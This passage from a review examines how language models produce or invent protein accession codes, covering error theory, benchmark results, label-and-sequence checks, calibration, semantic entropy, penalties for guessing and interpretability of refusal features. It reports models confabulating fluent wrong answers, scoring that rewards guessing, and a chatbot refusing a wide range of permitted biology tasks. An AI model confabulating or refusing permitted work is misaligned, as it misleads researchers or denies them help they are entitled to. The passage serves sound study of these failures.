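A model trained on text from 2024 could also have learned a pairing correctly and still give a code whose UniProt entry has since been removed. This is most likely for viruses, since the analysis found that only 12.5% of viral entries would remain, compared with 32.2% of bacterial ones. A test that counts every code without a live entry as fabricated, without also searching UniParc, will overstate how many codes a model invents.

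### A theory of errors on arbitrary facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a certain kind of model must make errors on facts that follow no pattern, even if everything in its training text is true. Their main example is a person's birthday, which a model cannot infer from the name.

In their mathematical setting, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. The training text consists of $N$ examples, each of which gives either the correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, $s$, is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by $N$. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

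$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $W$ is the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. If the last three terms are small, the model gets at least as large a share wrong as the share of facts that its training text states only once.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose a training text states accession numbers 1,000 times. Of these statements, 800 are about the same 40 famous proteins and 200 are about proteins that come up only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. By Turing's method, about one in five future statements will probably be about a protein that the text has not mentioned. No model could learn those accession numbers from the text, so a model that states accession numbers as readily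 as the text does will be wrong about one time in five.

The unavoidable errors are therefore on proteins missing from the training text. The model may have memorised the accession number of every protein that appears there once. Counting those proteins only helps to estimate how many are missing.

The term with $W$ allows for lucky guesses. It is about 0.005 for birthdays, which have 364 wrong answers, and nearly zero for six-character accessions, which have over 91 million. The term with $N$ matters more. It is 0.118 for a million examples and 0.015 for 100 million, so with a singleton rate of 20%, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million examples and 18.5% for 100 million.

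The last term, $\delta$, determines which models the theorem covers. It is the difference between the training text and the model's own output in the share of statements to which the model gives more than a small threshold probability. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its output is so unlike the training text that $\delta$ is large and the bound does not imply any errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, pushes $\delta$ towards zero. The bound therefore applies to base models, which have been through only that stage. Developers then train them further to act as assistants, and could in principle teach them to decline to answer, although scoring rules that reward guessing discourage this.

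In 2024, Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the bound that did not include questions or "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) shows that, without a further assumption, one form of that result gives no useful bound once the training corpus is too large relative to the number of unseen statements. The newer theorem avoids this problem because its correction for $N$ shrinks as the corpus grows.

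Accessions fit the theorem's central assumption well because they are almost entirely arbitrary, but they fit some of its other assumptions less well. The theorem assumes one correct answer, but granzyme A has three UniProt accessions, P12544, A4PHN1 and Q6IB36, because curators merge duplicate records. It also assumes one way of asking each question, but UniProt lists alternative names for granzyme A, including "CTL tryptase" and "Hanukkah factor". A model might have learned the accession under one name and fail to give it under another.

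The theorem's weakest assumption is that the training text is a random sample of all the questions people might ask. If a company trained a model on a complete copy of UniProt, each code might appear only once, which would make the singleton rate very high. But no protein in the database would be missing from the training text, so the high rate would not imply any unavoidable errors. Whether the model had memorised millions of codes after seeing each one once would depend on its capacity and training, which the theorem does not cover.

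The theory also suggests that a model given a sequence instead of a name may identify the protein correctly and then add a guessed accession number. A model that has learned a family's patterns can often name a new member correctly, since relatives tend to share names. But relatives don't share accession numbers, so the model can name a protein correctly without ever having seen its accession number.

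### Which codes do models get right?

Outsiders cannot test the bound directly on commercial models because they cannot count singletons in the training text. In *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024) instead counted how often the codes for proteins and other biological terms appear in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. They also gave GPT-4 the names of these terms and asked for the matching codes.

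| What GPT-4 had to supply | Items | Correct | Average mentions of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene symbol for a human protein | 3,974 | 95% | 11,366 |
| UniProt accession for a human protein | 3,979 | 46% | 29 |
| Gene Ontology code for a part of the cell | 1,839 | 33% | 17 |
| Human Phenotype Ontology code for a symptom or sign | 18,800 | 8% | 1 |

An ontology is an organised vocabulary in which each term has its own code. The codes in the last three rows are arbitrary, and models are less accurate on those that papers mention less often. Gene symbols are short, memorable names that a model can partly construct from the protein's name, such as GFAP for glial fibrillary acidic protein. Papers also use them as ordinary words.

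Comparing proteins within the UniProt set is more informative than comparing rows. Accuracy correlated at 0.32 with how often papers mention the accession, but at only 0.03 with how often they mention the protein's name. A model can therefore get a famous protein's accession wrong if papers rarely give it. GPT-4 found the right gene symbol for almost all of these proteins, so it usually recognised the name and failed only on the accession.

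The 46% probably overstates how well GPT-4 would perform on proteins in general. Do and colleagues chose the most heavily annotated human proteins and left out about 16,000 others. They also counted all wrong accessions together, so their result does not show how many were fabricated. Most curated human proteins have six-character codes, so the arithmetic above suggests that many of GPT-4's wrong answers were real or retired codes of other proteins.

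*Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) extended the work to two models and nearly complete vocabularies. GPT-4o gave the right code for 8.8% of 18,988 symptom terms and 17.8% of 4,023 cell-component terms. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, was right for 9.3% and 16.7%.

In the databases, 40% of the symptom terms are never applied to a disease, and 54% of the cell-component terms are never applied to a protein. The models found the right code for only 0.3% of the unused symptom terms and 0.4% of the unused cell-component terms. Their accuracy on the terms in use therefore works out at about 15% for symptoms and between 36% and 39% for cell components. The theory predicts this gap, since a model has little chance to learn a code that hardly anyone writes down.

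Hier and colleagues then tried to predict each success from nine features of the term and its code. The strongest predictors were measures of use, while the term's length and its depth in the vocabulary mattered little. For symptoms, their statistical model ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 95% of the time. Its overall accuracy was 93 to 95%, only slightly better than the 91% achieved by predicting failure for every term.

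Models also did better on symptom terms whose codes began with three zeros, but this didn't hold for cell components. Hier and colleagues attribute the effect to the way tokenisers split the digits. Low numbers may also belong to older terms, which people have had longer to write about, and counts of database use and mentions in papers might not fully capture this extra coverage.

The prompt also limits what these results show, because it told the models to return only the code in the required format and left them no acceptable way to decline. The results show how often a model can supply the right code, but not how often it would give a wrong one if it were free to decline.

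In January 2025, Forero asked six free chatbots, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, to convert 100 human gene symbols to Ensembl codes. They averaged 5% correct, their worst result on any task. Most of the wrong codes belonged to other genes, and some did not exist. One mouse code, which DeepSeek gave for the gene Adamts17, had been retired. Llama answered "Not found" for SPNS3, which has a code, so a chatbot could decline to give a code in this test.

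The wrong codes resemble real ones. In Forero's human examples, all five codes that the chatbots supplied have five zeros followed by a number between 108,779 and 177,697, so the models had learned the usual range as well as the format. Even if all of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes had numbers between 100,000 and 199,999, a random number in that range would match one of them only a fifth of the time. Including non-coding genes would raise that share, but most of the codes matched real genes, which still suggests that the models often reproduced real codes from their training text and attached them to the wrong genes. Three of the genes whose codes were given for other genes, IL13, CD151 and Creb1, are widely studied, which may be why the models produced their codes. But Forero selected these examples, so they may not be typical.

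The same chatbots did well when Forero asked for the mouse counterparts of human genes. Mouse gene symbols are usually the human ones with different capitalization, so a model can follow a pattern. The poor result on Ensembl codes is also consistent with the GeneTuring test, in which GPT-4o nearly always failed at the reverse conversion. All these models are old, so their scores should not be taken as estimates for current ones.

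The domain test by Mungall and Joachimiak is more recent, although it covered Pfam codes. It gave the models sequences and let them choose which domains to report.

| Model | Domains reported | Correct Pfam accession |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 70 | 62 (89%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 45 (88%) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 28 | 23 (82%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 9 (23%) |

Pfam codes consist of PF followed by five digits and are as arbitrary as UniProt accession numbers. With more than 20,000 families to choose from, a model could not plausibly score above 80% by guessing. Extra tools might have helped the Claude models, but Neon did not have any.

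Current models may still invent accessions despite these scores. A Pfam code belongs to a whole family and appears in the records of all its members, often thousands, whereas a UniProt accession identifies a single record. Few Pfam codes are likely to appear only once in a large training corpus, so a low error rate for them and a high one for the accessions of obscure proteins would both fit the theory. The models could also leave out any domain they did not recognise, as Neon often did, while Forero's chatbots had to address every gene on the list. A fair test of progress would involve asking current models for the UniProt or GenBank accessions of proteins that papers rarely mention, letting them decline, and counting fabricated, misassigned and retired codes separately.

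### Checking the code together with its label

A user can check whether a code is right without knowing why the model produced it. ai4curation's *How to Make Identifiers Hallucination-Resistant* describes a simple method in which the user asks the model for both the code and its official label. Software then checks the code's format, looks the code up in the database, and compares the label there with the model's.

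The format check alone does little to catch invented accession numbers. It rejects Z99999, which ai4curation uses as an example of a fake UniProt code, because a code that starts with Z needs a letter in third place. But P99999, which looks just as invented, is the accession number of human cytochrome c. UniProt codes also lack a check digit, the extra character that lets software detect typing errors in book and card numbers, so one wrong character often produces another valid code.

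Two of Forero's examples show what the lookup adds. Forero asked only for codes, so the labels below are what a model would presumably have given with them. In the hypothetical last row, the user supplies a sequence instead of a gene symbol.

| User's input | Model's code and label | Label in Ensembl | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANKS6 | ENSG00000108779, ANKS6 | No record | Rejected, fabricated |
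| TSPAN16 | ENSG00000177697, TSPAN16 | CD151 | Rejected, misassigned |
| The protein sequence of TSPAN16 | ENSG00000177697, CD151 | CD151 | Accepted, but wrong |

The check catches the first two errors because a model can pass it only by producing a real code and the label that goes with it. A random code would almost never match the label. ai4curation reports that the method works well but does not compare error rates with and without it.

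It will also reject some correct answers. "Hanukkah factor" is another name for granzyme A, but it fails a strict comparison with the official label. Software that compares codes letter by letter would also reject Q6IB36, although it is one of granzyme A's accessions. A good implementation therefore has to accept synonyms and merged records, and check an archive for retired codes before classifying them as fabricated.

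Another solution is to ask the model for terms in words and use separate software to find the matching codes. Joachimiak, Caufield and colleagues (2024) did this with Gene Ontology terms in *Gene Set Summarization Using Large Language Models*, where they had GPT models describe what groups of genes have in common. They chose this method because they had often seen such models produce "likely seeming" identifiers. It prevents fabricated codes, but a wrong term will still lead to a wrong code.

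The last row of the table is the more serious problem for anyone who starts with a sequence. TSPAN16 and CD151 both belong to the tetraspanins, a family of membrane proteins. A model could recognise the family, pick the better-known member and give that member's correct accession. The accession and label would match, so they would pass the check, but they would describe a different protein from the one the user has. If Neon had added DDI2's real accession when it mistook ASPRV1 for DDI2, that pair would have passed too.

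To catch this error, the software has to retrieve the sequence stored under the code and align it with the user's. A full-length match at or near 100% identity supports the accession, while a partial match or lower identity suggests that the record belongs to a related protein. Even a perfect match may not identify the right record, since the six monkeys with the same insulin precursor have six accessions. If the user's protein is new and has no record, no accession is correct. The software will then reject any code the model gives, unless the code belongs to a known protein with almost the same sequence.

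## Does a model's stated confidence show when it is guessing?

Searching a database helps less when an unknown protein has no close relative in it. A biologist then has to judge from the model's answers alone whether the model is guessing, and most users cannot inspect a commercial model's internals. They can ask the model how sure it is, ask the same question several times, or give it a reason to decline.

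A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are correct. If a model names 100 proteins with 70% confidence each, about 70 of the names should be right. But even a calibrated model's confidence may not show which answers are guesses. If a model gets 40 of 100 proteins right and states 40% confidence for every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, a small independent project, had this problem. Its overall calibration score ranked GPT-4o first because the model's constant confidence happened to match its constant accuracy.

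Researchers therefore also measure how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that the signal marks a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

### Asking whether the model recognises the protein

In their test of 12 proteins with newly released structures, Mungall and Joachimiak also asked the models whether they recognised each sequence as a specific known protein. The table compares the models' answers with how well they predicted the structures.

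| Model and effort | Proteins it claimed to recognise (of 12) | Secondary structure correct | Contacts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, high | 4 | 54% | 8% |
| Fable 5.2, high | 2 | 76% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, medium | 1 | 69% | 28% |
| Opus 5.5, high | 0 | 73% | 19% |

Opus 4.6 claimed to recognize proteins most often and had the lowest structure scores. On secondary structure, it scored below the 57% that would come from giving every residue of a protein the same label. The number of proteins a model claims to recognize is therefore a poor guide to its knowledge of proteins.

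These counts cannot show that a model recalled a protein or had seen it in training. The low structure scores also do not prove that Opus 4.6's four claims were false, because a model could have memorised a protein's name without learning its shape. The graders assessed function answers from only the three frontier models, so it is also unclear whether Opus 4.6 correctly named the proteins it claimed to know.

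Which proteins a model claims to recognise may be more informative. Fable 5.2 claimed to recognise ASPRV1, which it identified correctly, and the bacterial regulator MrtR, which it got partly right. It did not claim to recognise either of the two proteins it clearly misidentified. This is encouraging but could be chance, because Fable 5.2 was at least partly right about seven of the 12 proteins, and two proteins picked at random would both be among those seven about 32% of the time.

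A model's claim to recognise a protein is at best a sign of recall. The absence of a claim is even less informative, because the model could be either inferring the protein's function from its family or guessing. Opus 5.5 did not claim to recognise any of the proteins, but it identified the function of four correctly, possibly by inferring it from their families.

Tone did not show when a model was guessing, either. But Mungall and Joachimiak do not report numerical confidence for each answer, so a model might still give lower percentages for its errors if asked.

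### Species that do not exist

A much larger test of self-reported knowledge used names instead of sequences. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), a team led by the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research in Germany, made up 200 names of bacterial species and asked 57 models how much they knew about each.

The names came in four groups of 50. The first group used pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field", and the second used invented Latin, such as "Solispira lumina". The third combined a real genus with an invented species name ("Mycobacterium ferrum"), and the fourth combined an invented genus with a real species name ("Temporibacter coli"). The models had to rate their knowledge as limited, moderate or extensive, or answer "NA" if the species was not real or they had no information. The only correct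 answer for all 200 names was "NA".

Claims of some knowledge about the invented species appeared in 33.6% of the models' answers. Error rates ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5% of the names, and Grok 4 96%. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so current ones may do better.

Many of these errors were mild. On the project's website, *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, the range falls to between zero and about 65% when only claims of moderate or extensive knowledge count as errors. The test asked only for a rating, so a model that chose "limited" may not have invented any facts about the species.

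The wording of the prompt mattered for weaker models. Llama 3 8B claimed knowledge of 98% of the invented species when the prompt did not let it decline by answering "NA", and of 97.5% when a short prompt did. A longer prompt, which defined "limited" by criteria such as fewer than ten scientific articles, reduced this to 74%.

An invented name is an easier test than an unfamiliar sequence. The name appears nowhere in the training data, which is a good reason to answer "NA". A newly discovered protein is also absent from the training data, but a model may still be able to infer its family correctly, so it has to judge whether the pattern of residues supports a particular answer.

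A model could also score perfectly on the invented names by answering "NA" every time. GPT-5 nano, the top scorer, gave "NA" for about twice as many real species as other models, so some of its success may reflect a general tendency to answer "NA". The shuffled control for proteins has the same weakness. The three frontier models did very well on it but still misidentified real proteins.

Münch and colleagues also compared models' self-rated knowledge with their accuracy on real species, which is closer to what a user needs. The models had to assign traits such as cell shape and whether a species forms spores. The study measured balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy across the possible answers so that a model gains nothing by always choosing the most common one.

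| Self-rated knowledge | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Limited | 72.6% |
| Moderate | 76.2% |
| Extensive | 79.7% |

The ratings are therefore somewhat informative, but a gap of seven points is too small for a user to judge which individual answers to trust. The benefit also depended on the trait. When the researchers kept only the species a model rated as "extensive", the best accuracy on Gram staining, a standard way of classifying bacteria, rose from 69.5% to 98.1%, but the best accuracy on tolerance of extreme environments fell by seven points.

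Models also apply the labels differently. GPT-4 rated its knowledge as extensive for 111 of the 3,884 species, while the smaller GPT-4o mini did so for 1,391. Anyone who uses such ratings as a filter has to check separately for each model how reliable an "extensive" rating is.

### Asking about existence and asking for facts

The Helmholtz prompt told the models that a species might not be real. Someone who pastes in a sequence and asks "What protein is this?" gives no such warning and implies that there is a name to find. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) measured how much this matters, using more than 60,000 invented terms and names from medicine, science, law and other fields.

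When asked whether an invented concept existed, six small open models wrongly answered that it did 16.2% of the time. When asked what the concept meant, they answered as if it were real 33.4% of the time. Larger models showed the same pattern. For invented technical terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate was 2.8% on questions about existence and 35% on questions about meaning. A model may answer that it doesn't recognise something when asked directly, yet still describe it when asked a different question. If the same holds for proteins, asking "Do you recognise this sequence?" in a separate conversation may reveal a guess that "What protein is this?" would not.

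Jung and Gonen also found that models treat rare real concepts much like invented ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and dataset, abstention rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with those for rare concepts, but at only 0.32 with those for common ones. Tests with invented names may therefore be some guide to how models handle obscure proteins that a user mentions by name. They are less of a guide for sequences, where the model has to work out the name itself.

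### Asking the same question ten times

A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure of uncertainty. They sampled ten answers to each question and used a second language model to group those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so a change of wording does not count as disagreement. If $n_c$ of the $M$ answers fall into group $c$, the simplest version of semantic entropy is

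$$SE = -\sum_c \frac{n_c}{M} \ln \frac{n_c}{M}.$$

The unit is the nat, which is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Suppose a model answers ten times about one sequence and names a kinase seven times, a phosphatase twice and a methyltransferase once. The entropy is

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.80.$$

Ten different answers would give the maximum of 2.30, and ten identical answers would give 0.

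In one of the study's examples, the researchers asked Llama 2 70B what the protein STARD10 does. The model's answers included regulating a growth pathway, organising the cell's skeleton, controlling recombination and breaking down lipids. STARD10 actually transfers lipids. The answers were all fluent and specific, but they disagreed with one another, so the method correctly flagged a confabulation.

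Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording.

Semantic entropy cannot detect a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from their definition of confabulation, which covers only wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. But a model can make the same unsupported guess every time, as DeepECTransformer may have done with its repeated histidine kinase labels.

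The catalytic-residue test by Mungall and Joachimiak suggests that a model can repeat the same error when asked about a sequence again. In the first run, Opus 5.5 called eight mutant enzymes active, not counting the two whose database entries are in doubt. Only four of its 100 verdicts changed in the second run, so it repeated at least four of the eight apparent errors. A user who asked twice and trusted matching answers would have accepted those errors.

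Ten samples can also agree by chance. A model that gives its most common answer 75% of the time will still give it in all ten samples in about 6% of cases, because $0.75^{10} \approx 0.06$.

### Families, names and accessions

A model may guess only some of the claims in an answer, so semantic entropy is more useful when calculated for each claim separately. The following made-up example shows ten answers about one protein.

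| Claim | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Aspartic protease in all ten | 0 |
| Name | DDI2 seven times, ASPRV1 twice, pepsin once | 0.80 |
| Accession | Ten different codes | 2.30 |

A user who checked only the family would see perfect agreement across the ten answers and might trust the accession numbers too. Comparing whole answers would hide that agreement, because each answer has a different accession number. Scoring agreement separately for the family, name and accession number lets the user keep the family, treat the name as doubtful and discard the accession number.

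Accessions are easy to compare because software can match them character by character once it has linked merged records. Names are harder, because a program that lacks a synonym such as "Hanukkah factor" will treat equivalent answers as different. Vague answers are also a problem. "ASPRV1" implies "aspartic protease" but not the reverse, so the two would be put in different groups even though they are compatible. Farquhar and colleagues report that their method similarly separated answers giving a full date from those giving only the year.

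Descriptions of function are harder still to compare, because measures based on wording don't show whether two descriptions mean the same function. Bromberg Lab's *ProtTale*, a system that describes proteins in words, uses a language model to judge this instead. The same approach could group sampled answers, but the judging model's mistakes would then affect the entropy.

### How well does repeated sampling work on biological questions?

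*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions based on research abstracts. The four models tested had 3 to 8 billion parameters and answered between 36% and 50% of the questions correctly. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.83 on general trivia and 0.70 on a harder set of medical questions.

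An AUROC of 0.76 means that a random wrong answer had higher entropy than a random right one about three times in four. That helps to decide which answers to check first, but the rest may still be wrong. On the trivia questions, many answers from one model, Qwen3 4B, had an entropy of zero. Some of these were right and others wrong, so no entropy threshold could separate them.

Phillips and colleagues also used entropy to try to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. For each limit between 5% and 30%, they used one set of questions to set the highest entropy at which a model could answer, then applied that threshold to new questions. On BioASQ, the actual error rate missed the chosen limit by about 11 percentage points on average. With Ministral 8B, entropy-based methods could not bring the error rate below 15% unless the model answered very few questions. Adding a probe, a small classifier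 trained on the model's internal activations, lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy on BioASQ for three of the four models but improved some other measures.

These questions are in ordinary language, and the models are far smaller than Fable 5.2 or Neon, so the results do not show how well sampling would work on sequences. A fair test would give a current model unfamiliar proteins ten times each and check whether its answers vary more when they are wrong.

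### When is it worth answering?

Whether a model should answer also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention and a penalty of $\lambda$ points for an error. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - \lambda(1-p).$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means when $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, set $\lambda/(1+\lambda) = t$ and solve for the penalty:

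$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3 points. The table compares this rule with ordinary scoring, which gives zero for both errors and abstentions.

| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model that guesses the names of 100 proteins with a 20% chance each time will score about 20 points, while an equally knowledgeable model that abstains will score zero. Developers who select or train models on such scores will favour the one that guesses. With the penalty, the model that guesses would score about −220 points.

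The penalty can also change how good a set of results looks. In the function test on 12 proteins, Fable 5.2 had five clearly correct answers and two clearly wrong ones. Those seven answers would earn 5 points under ordinary scoring and −1 with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, less than the model would have earned by abstaining every time.

The right threshold depends on what the user stands to gain or lose. If a correct name saves a laboratory one month and a wrong one wastes three, the penalty of 3 is about right. A wrong accession does little harm if software checks it immediately, so the threshold can be lower. A model can also apply the threshold to each claim separately. If it is 95% sure of a protein's family but only 50% sure of its name, it should give only the family.

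This rule works only if the model's confidence is reasonably calibrated. A model that states 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time will answer when it should abstain, and will lose 0.6 points per answer on average. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes how training after pretraining can reduce a model's false statements while making it less calibrated. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes deliberately miscalibrating a model by concentrating its probability on well-learned facts, so that it makes fewer false statements.

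Counting abstentions also has pitfalls. Jung and Gonen found that the models that most often declined to describe invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones. Of 64 abstentions they checked by hand, 11 included a false claim about something related. A model might similarly decline to name a protein but invent a motif to explain why.

Some refusals have nothing to do with uncertainty about the answer. *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, LatchBio's report on its own biology benchmarks, found that Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one benchmark and refused a wide range of biological questions on others. Anthropic's safeguards block many biology requests, so counting every refusal as an abstention could make the model seem better at judging what it knows than it is.

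## Do models have an internal signal for recognising something?

As a language model reads a prompt, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation, and a series of layers adjusts that list to compute the answer. Researchers who can run a model themselves can record its activations. If these reliably differed between things the model recognises and things it doesn't, researchers could use them to detect when a confident-looking answer is a guess. The best evidence for such a difference comes from the names of people, films and other well-known things, not from biological sequences.

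### Features for known and unknown names

An activation typically contains thousands of numbers, and few of them mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations into more readable parts. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ that can approximately rebuild any activation $h$:

$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i,$$

where almost all the weights $a_i$ are zero. Researchers call each direction a feature, and they work out what it responds to from the texts that give it the largest weights. To test whether the model uses a feature, they add its direction to the activation or subtract it, and see how the answer changes. This is called steering.

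*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) applied this method to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. It found some features that respond to names the model can recall facts about, including one that detects known athletes, and others that respond to names the model has no facts about. Steering the model with these features made it refuse questions about entities it knew, and invent facts about unknown entities when it would otherwise have declined. The features therefore help determine whether the model answers.

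### How a familiar name leads to a confabulation

A few months later, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model. They found that a pathway for declining to answer is active by default and that features representing known entities suppress it. They suggested that many confabulations happen when these features suppress the pathway by mistake.

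Suppose a user asks for the title of a famous chemist's doctoral thesis, which the model never learned. On this account, the error develops as follows:

1. The pathway for "I can't answer" is active when the question arrives.
2. The model has seen the chemist's name many times, so its known-entity features respond.
3. Those features suppress the refusal.
4. The model tries to recall the thesis title, but there is nothing to recall.
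5. The refusal is still suppressed, so the model writes a plausible title.

If the model has never heard of the chemist, step 2 fails and the model declines. Confabulation is therefore most likely when the model recognises a name well enough not to decline but lacks the requested fact. The signal tracks whether the model knows the chemist, so it doesn't show the user whether the model knows the thesis.

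### A challenge from small models

Both studies used models that are now old. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports a more recent test that complicates the account. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some were about obscure facts that the model had probably seen in training but was likely to get wrong, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards (Rod Steiger). The counts below are calculated from the totals and percentages that Kazei reports.

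| Type of question | Questions | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the training cutoff | 143 | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 95 | 147 | 246 |

The model's refusals did not track whether it knew the answer. It got 102 obscure questions wrong and declined none of them. It refused only questions about events after its training ended, nearly all of which mention a year. Kazei concludes that the date cue, not the model's uncertainty, triggered the refusals. A defender of the default-refusal account could reply that the obscure questions also mention familiar things, such as the Academy Awards, which would suppress a refusal.

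Kazei then looked for a direction in the activations that controls refusal. Three methods gave three directions, between 50 and 81 degrees apart. Pushing the activations along any of them made the model open like a refusal, usually with the word "As", on most questions where it had previously confabulated. Only about a third of these responses were refusals, and in the rest the model went on to answer the question. Forcing the same opening without changing the activations produced the same share of refusals. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into confabulations but left correct answers intact. In Qwen3-1.7B, these directions seem to control how an answer begins and have little to do with what the model knows.

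The search found no feature for confabulation itself. Kazei interprets a confabulation as an ordinary attempt to answer when the fact is missing. If this also holds for larger models, looking for a "guessing" feature may be futile, because a model would produce guesses and correct answers in much the same way.

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to refuse by default, while Qwen3-1.7B seems to answer. Training may explain part of the difference. Kazei notes that Meta taught Llama 3 to refuse questions it had answered confidently and wrongly, while the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. The default-refusal pathway may therefore depend on training, and a finding about one model may not apply to another.

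### Could a familiar motif suppress a refusal?

A pasted sequence has no name for the model to recognise, but it may contain a pattern that the model has seen in thousands of other proteins, such as the HRD motif of kinases. The motif may activate features for the protein family, and these may suppress the model's refusal as a famous name does. The model would then name a specific protein even though it had never learned the one the user pasted in. This is speculation, because the evidence so far comes from names, but it can be tested.

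This hypothesis predicts that near misses will be common for unfamiliar proteins from familiar families. Neon's confusion of ASPRV1 with DDI2 fits this. All three frontier models abstained on AcrIIA17, which also fits if they found no familiar family in it. These are single cases, and a better test would include only the proteins that a model fails to name correctly. If the hypothesis is right, the model should abstain less often on those from large, well-studied families than on isolated ones, even though it names more of the large-family proteins correctly overall.

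Shuffling breaks up most motifs, so the refusal should stay active. This agrees with the domain test by Mungall and Joachimiak, in which the three frontier models almost never reported a domain in a shuffled copy. Opus 4.6 often did at high effort, perhaps because it treated chance motifs as familiar. The hypothesis also predicts that if a researcher pasted an intact motif back into a shuffled sequence, a model should start naming families again, whereas a model that weighs the whole sequence should not.

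The same error can occur again when a model is asked for an accession number. Once the model has called a protein granzyme A, the familiar name could keep it from declining to give the accession number, whether or not it ever learned that number. If so, models should invent accession numbers most often for famous proteins whose numbers rarely appear in text, and should decline more often for obscure proteins. Do and colleagues show that a protein's name and its accession number can differ in familiarity, but their results concern accuracy, not whether a famous name makes refusal less likely.

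Kazei's results suggest a rival explanation, that refusal depends mainly on the form of the question. This would also fit the GeneTuring test, where models often declined questions about raw DNA but rarely declined to convert Ensembl codes. Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the protein's familiarity and the form of the question one at a time.

### The Jacobian lens

Researchers have to choose a feature before they can steer a model with it. Two tools that Anthropic published in 2026 turn an activation into words, so researchers do not have to decide in advance what to look for.

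Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. A small change to an activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, carries through to the model's final layer at that token and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes that effect. The researchers averaged it over token positions and a thousand ordinary texts:

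$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The method reads an activation by multiplying it by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's last step, which converts a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This gives a ranked list of tokens. Averaging over many texts picks out what an activation generally makes the model likely to say, rather than its effect in one context.

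The main tests used questions with an unstated intermediate step. When Claude read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The lens therefore often, but not always, picks out something the model uses.

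### What the lens shows for a protein

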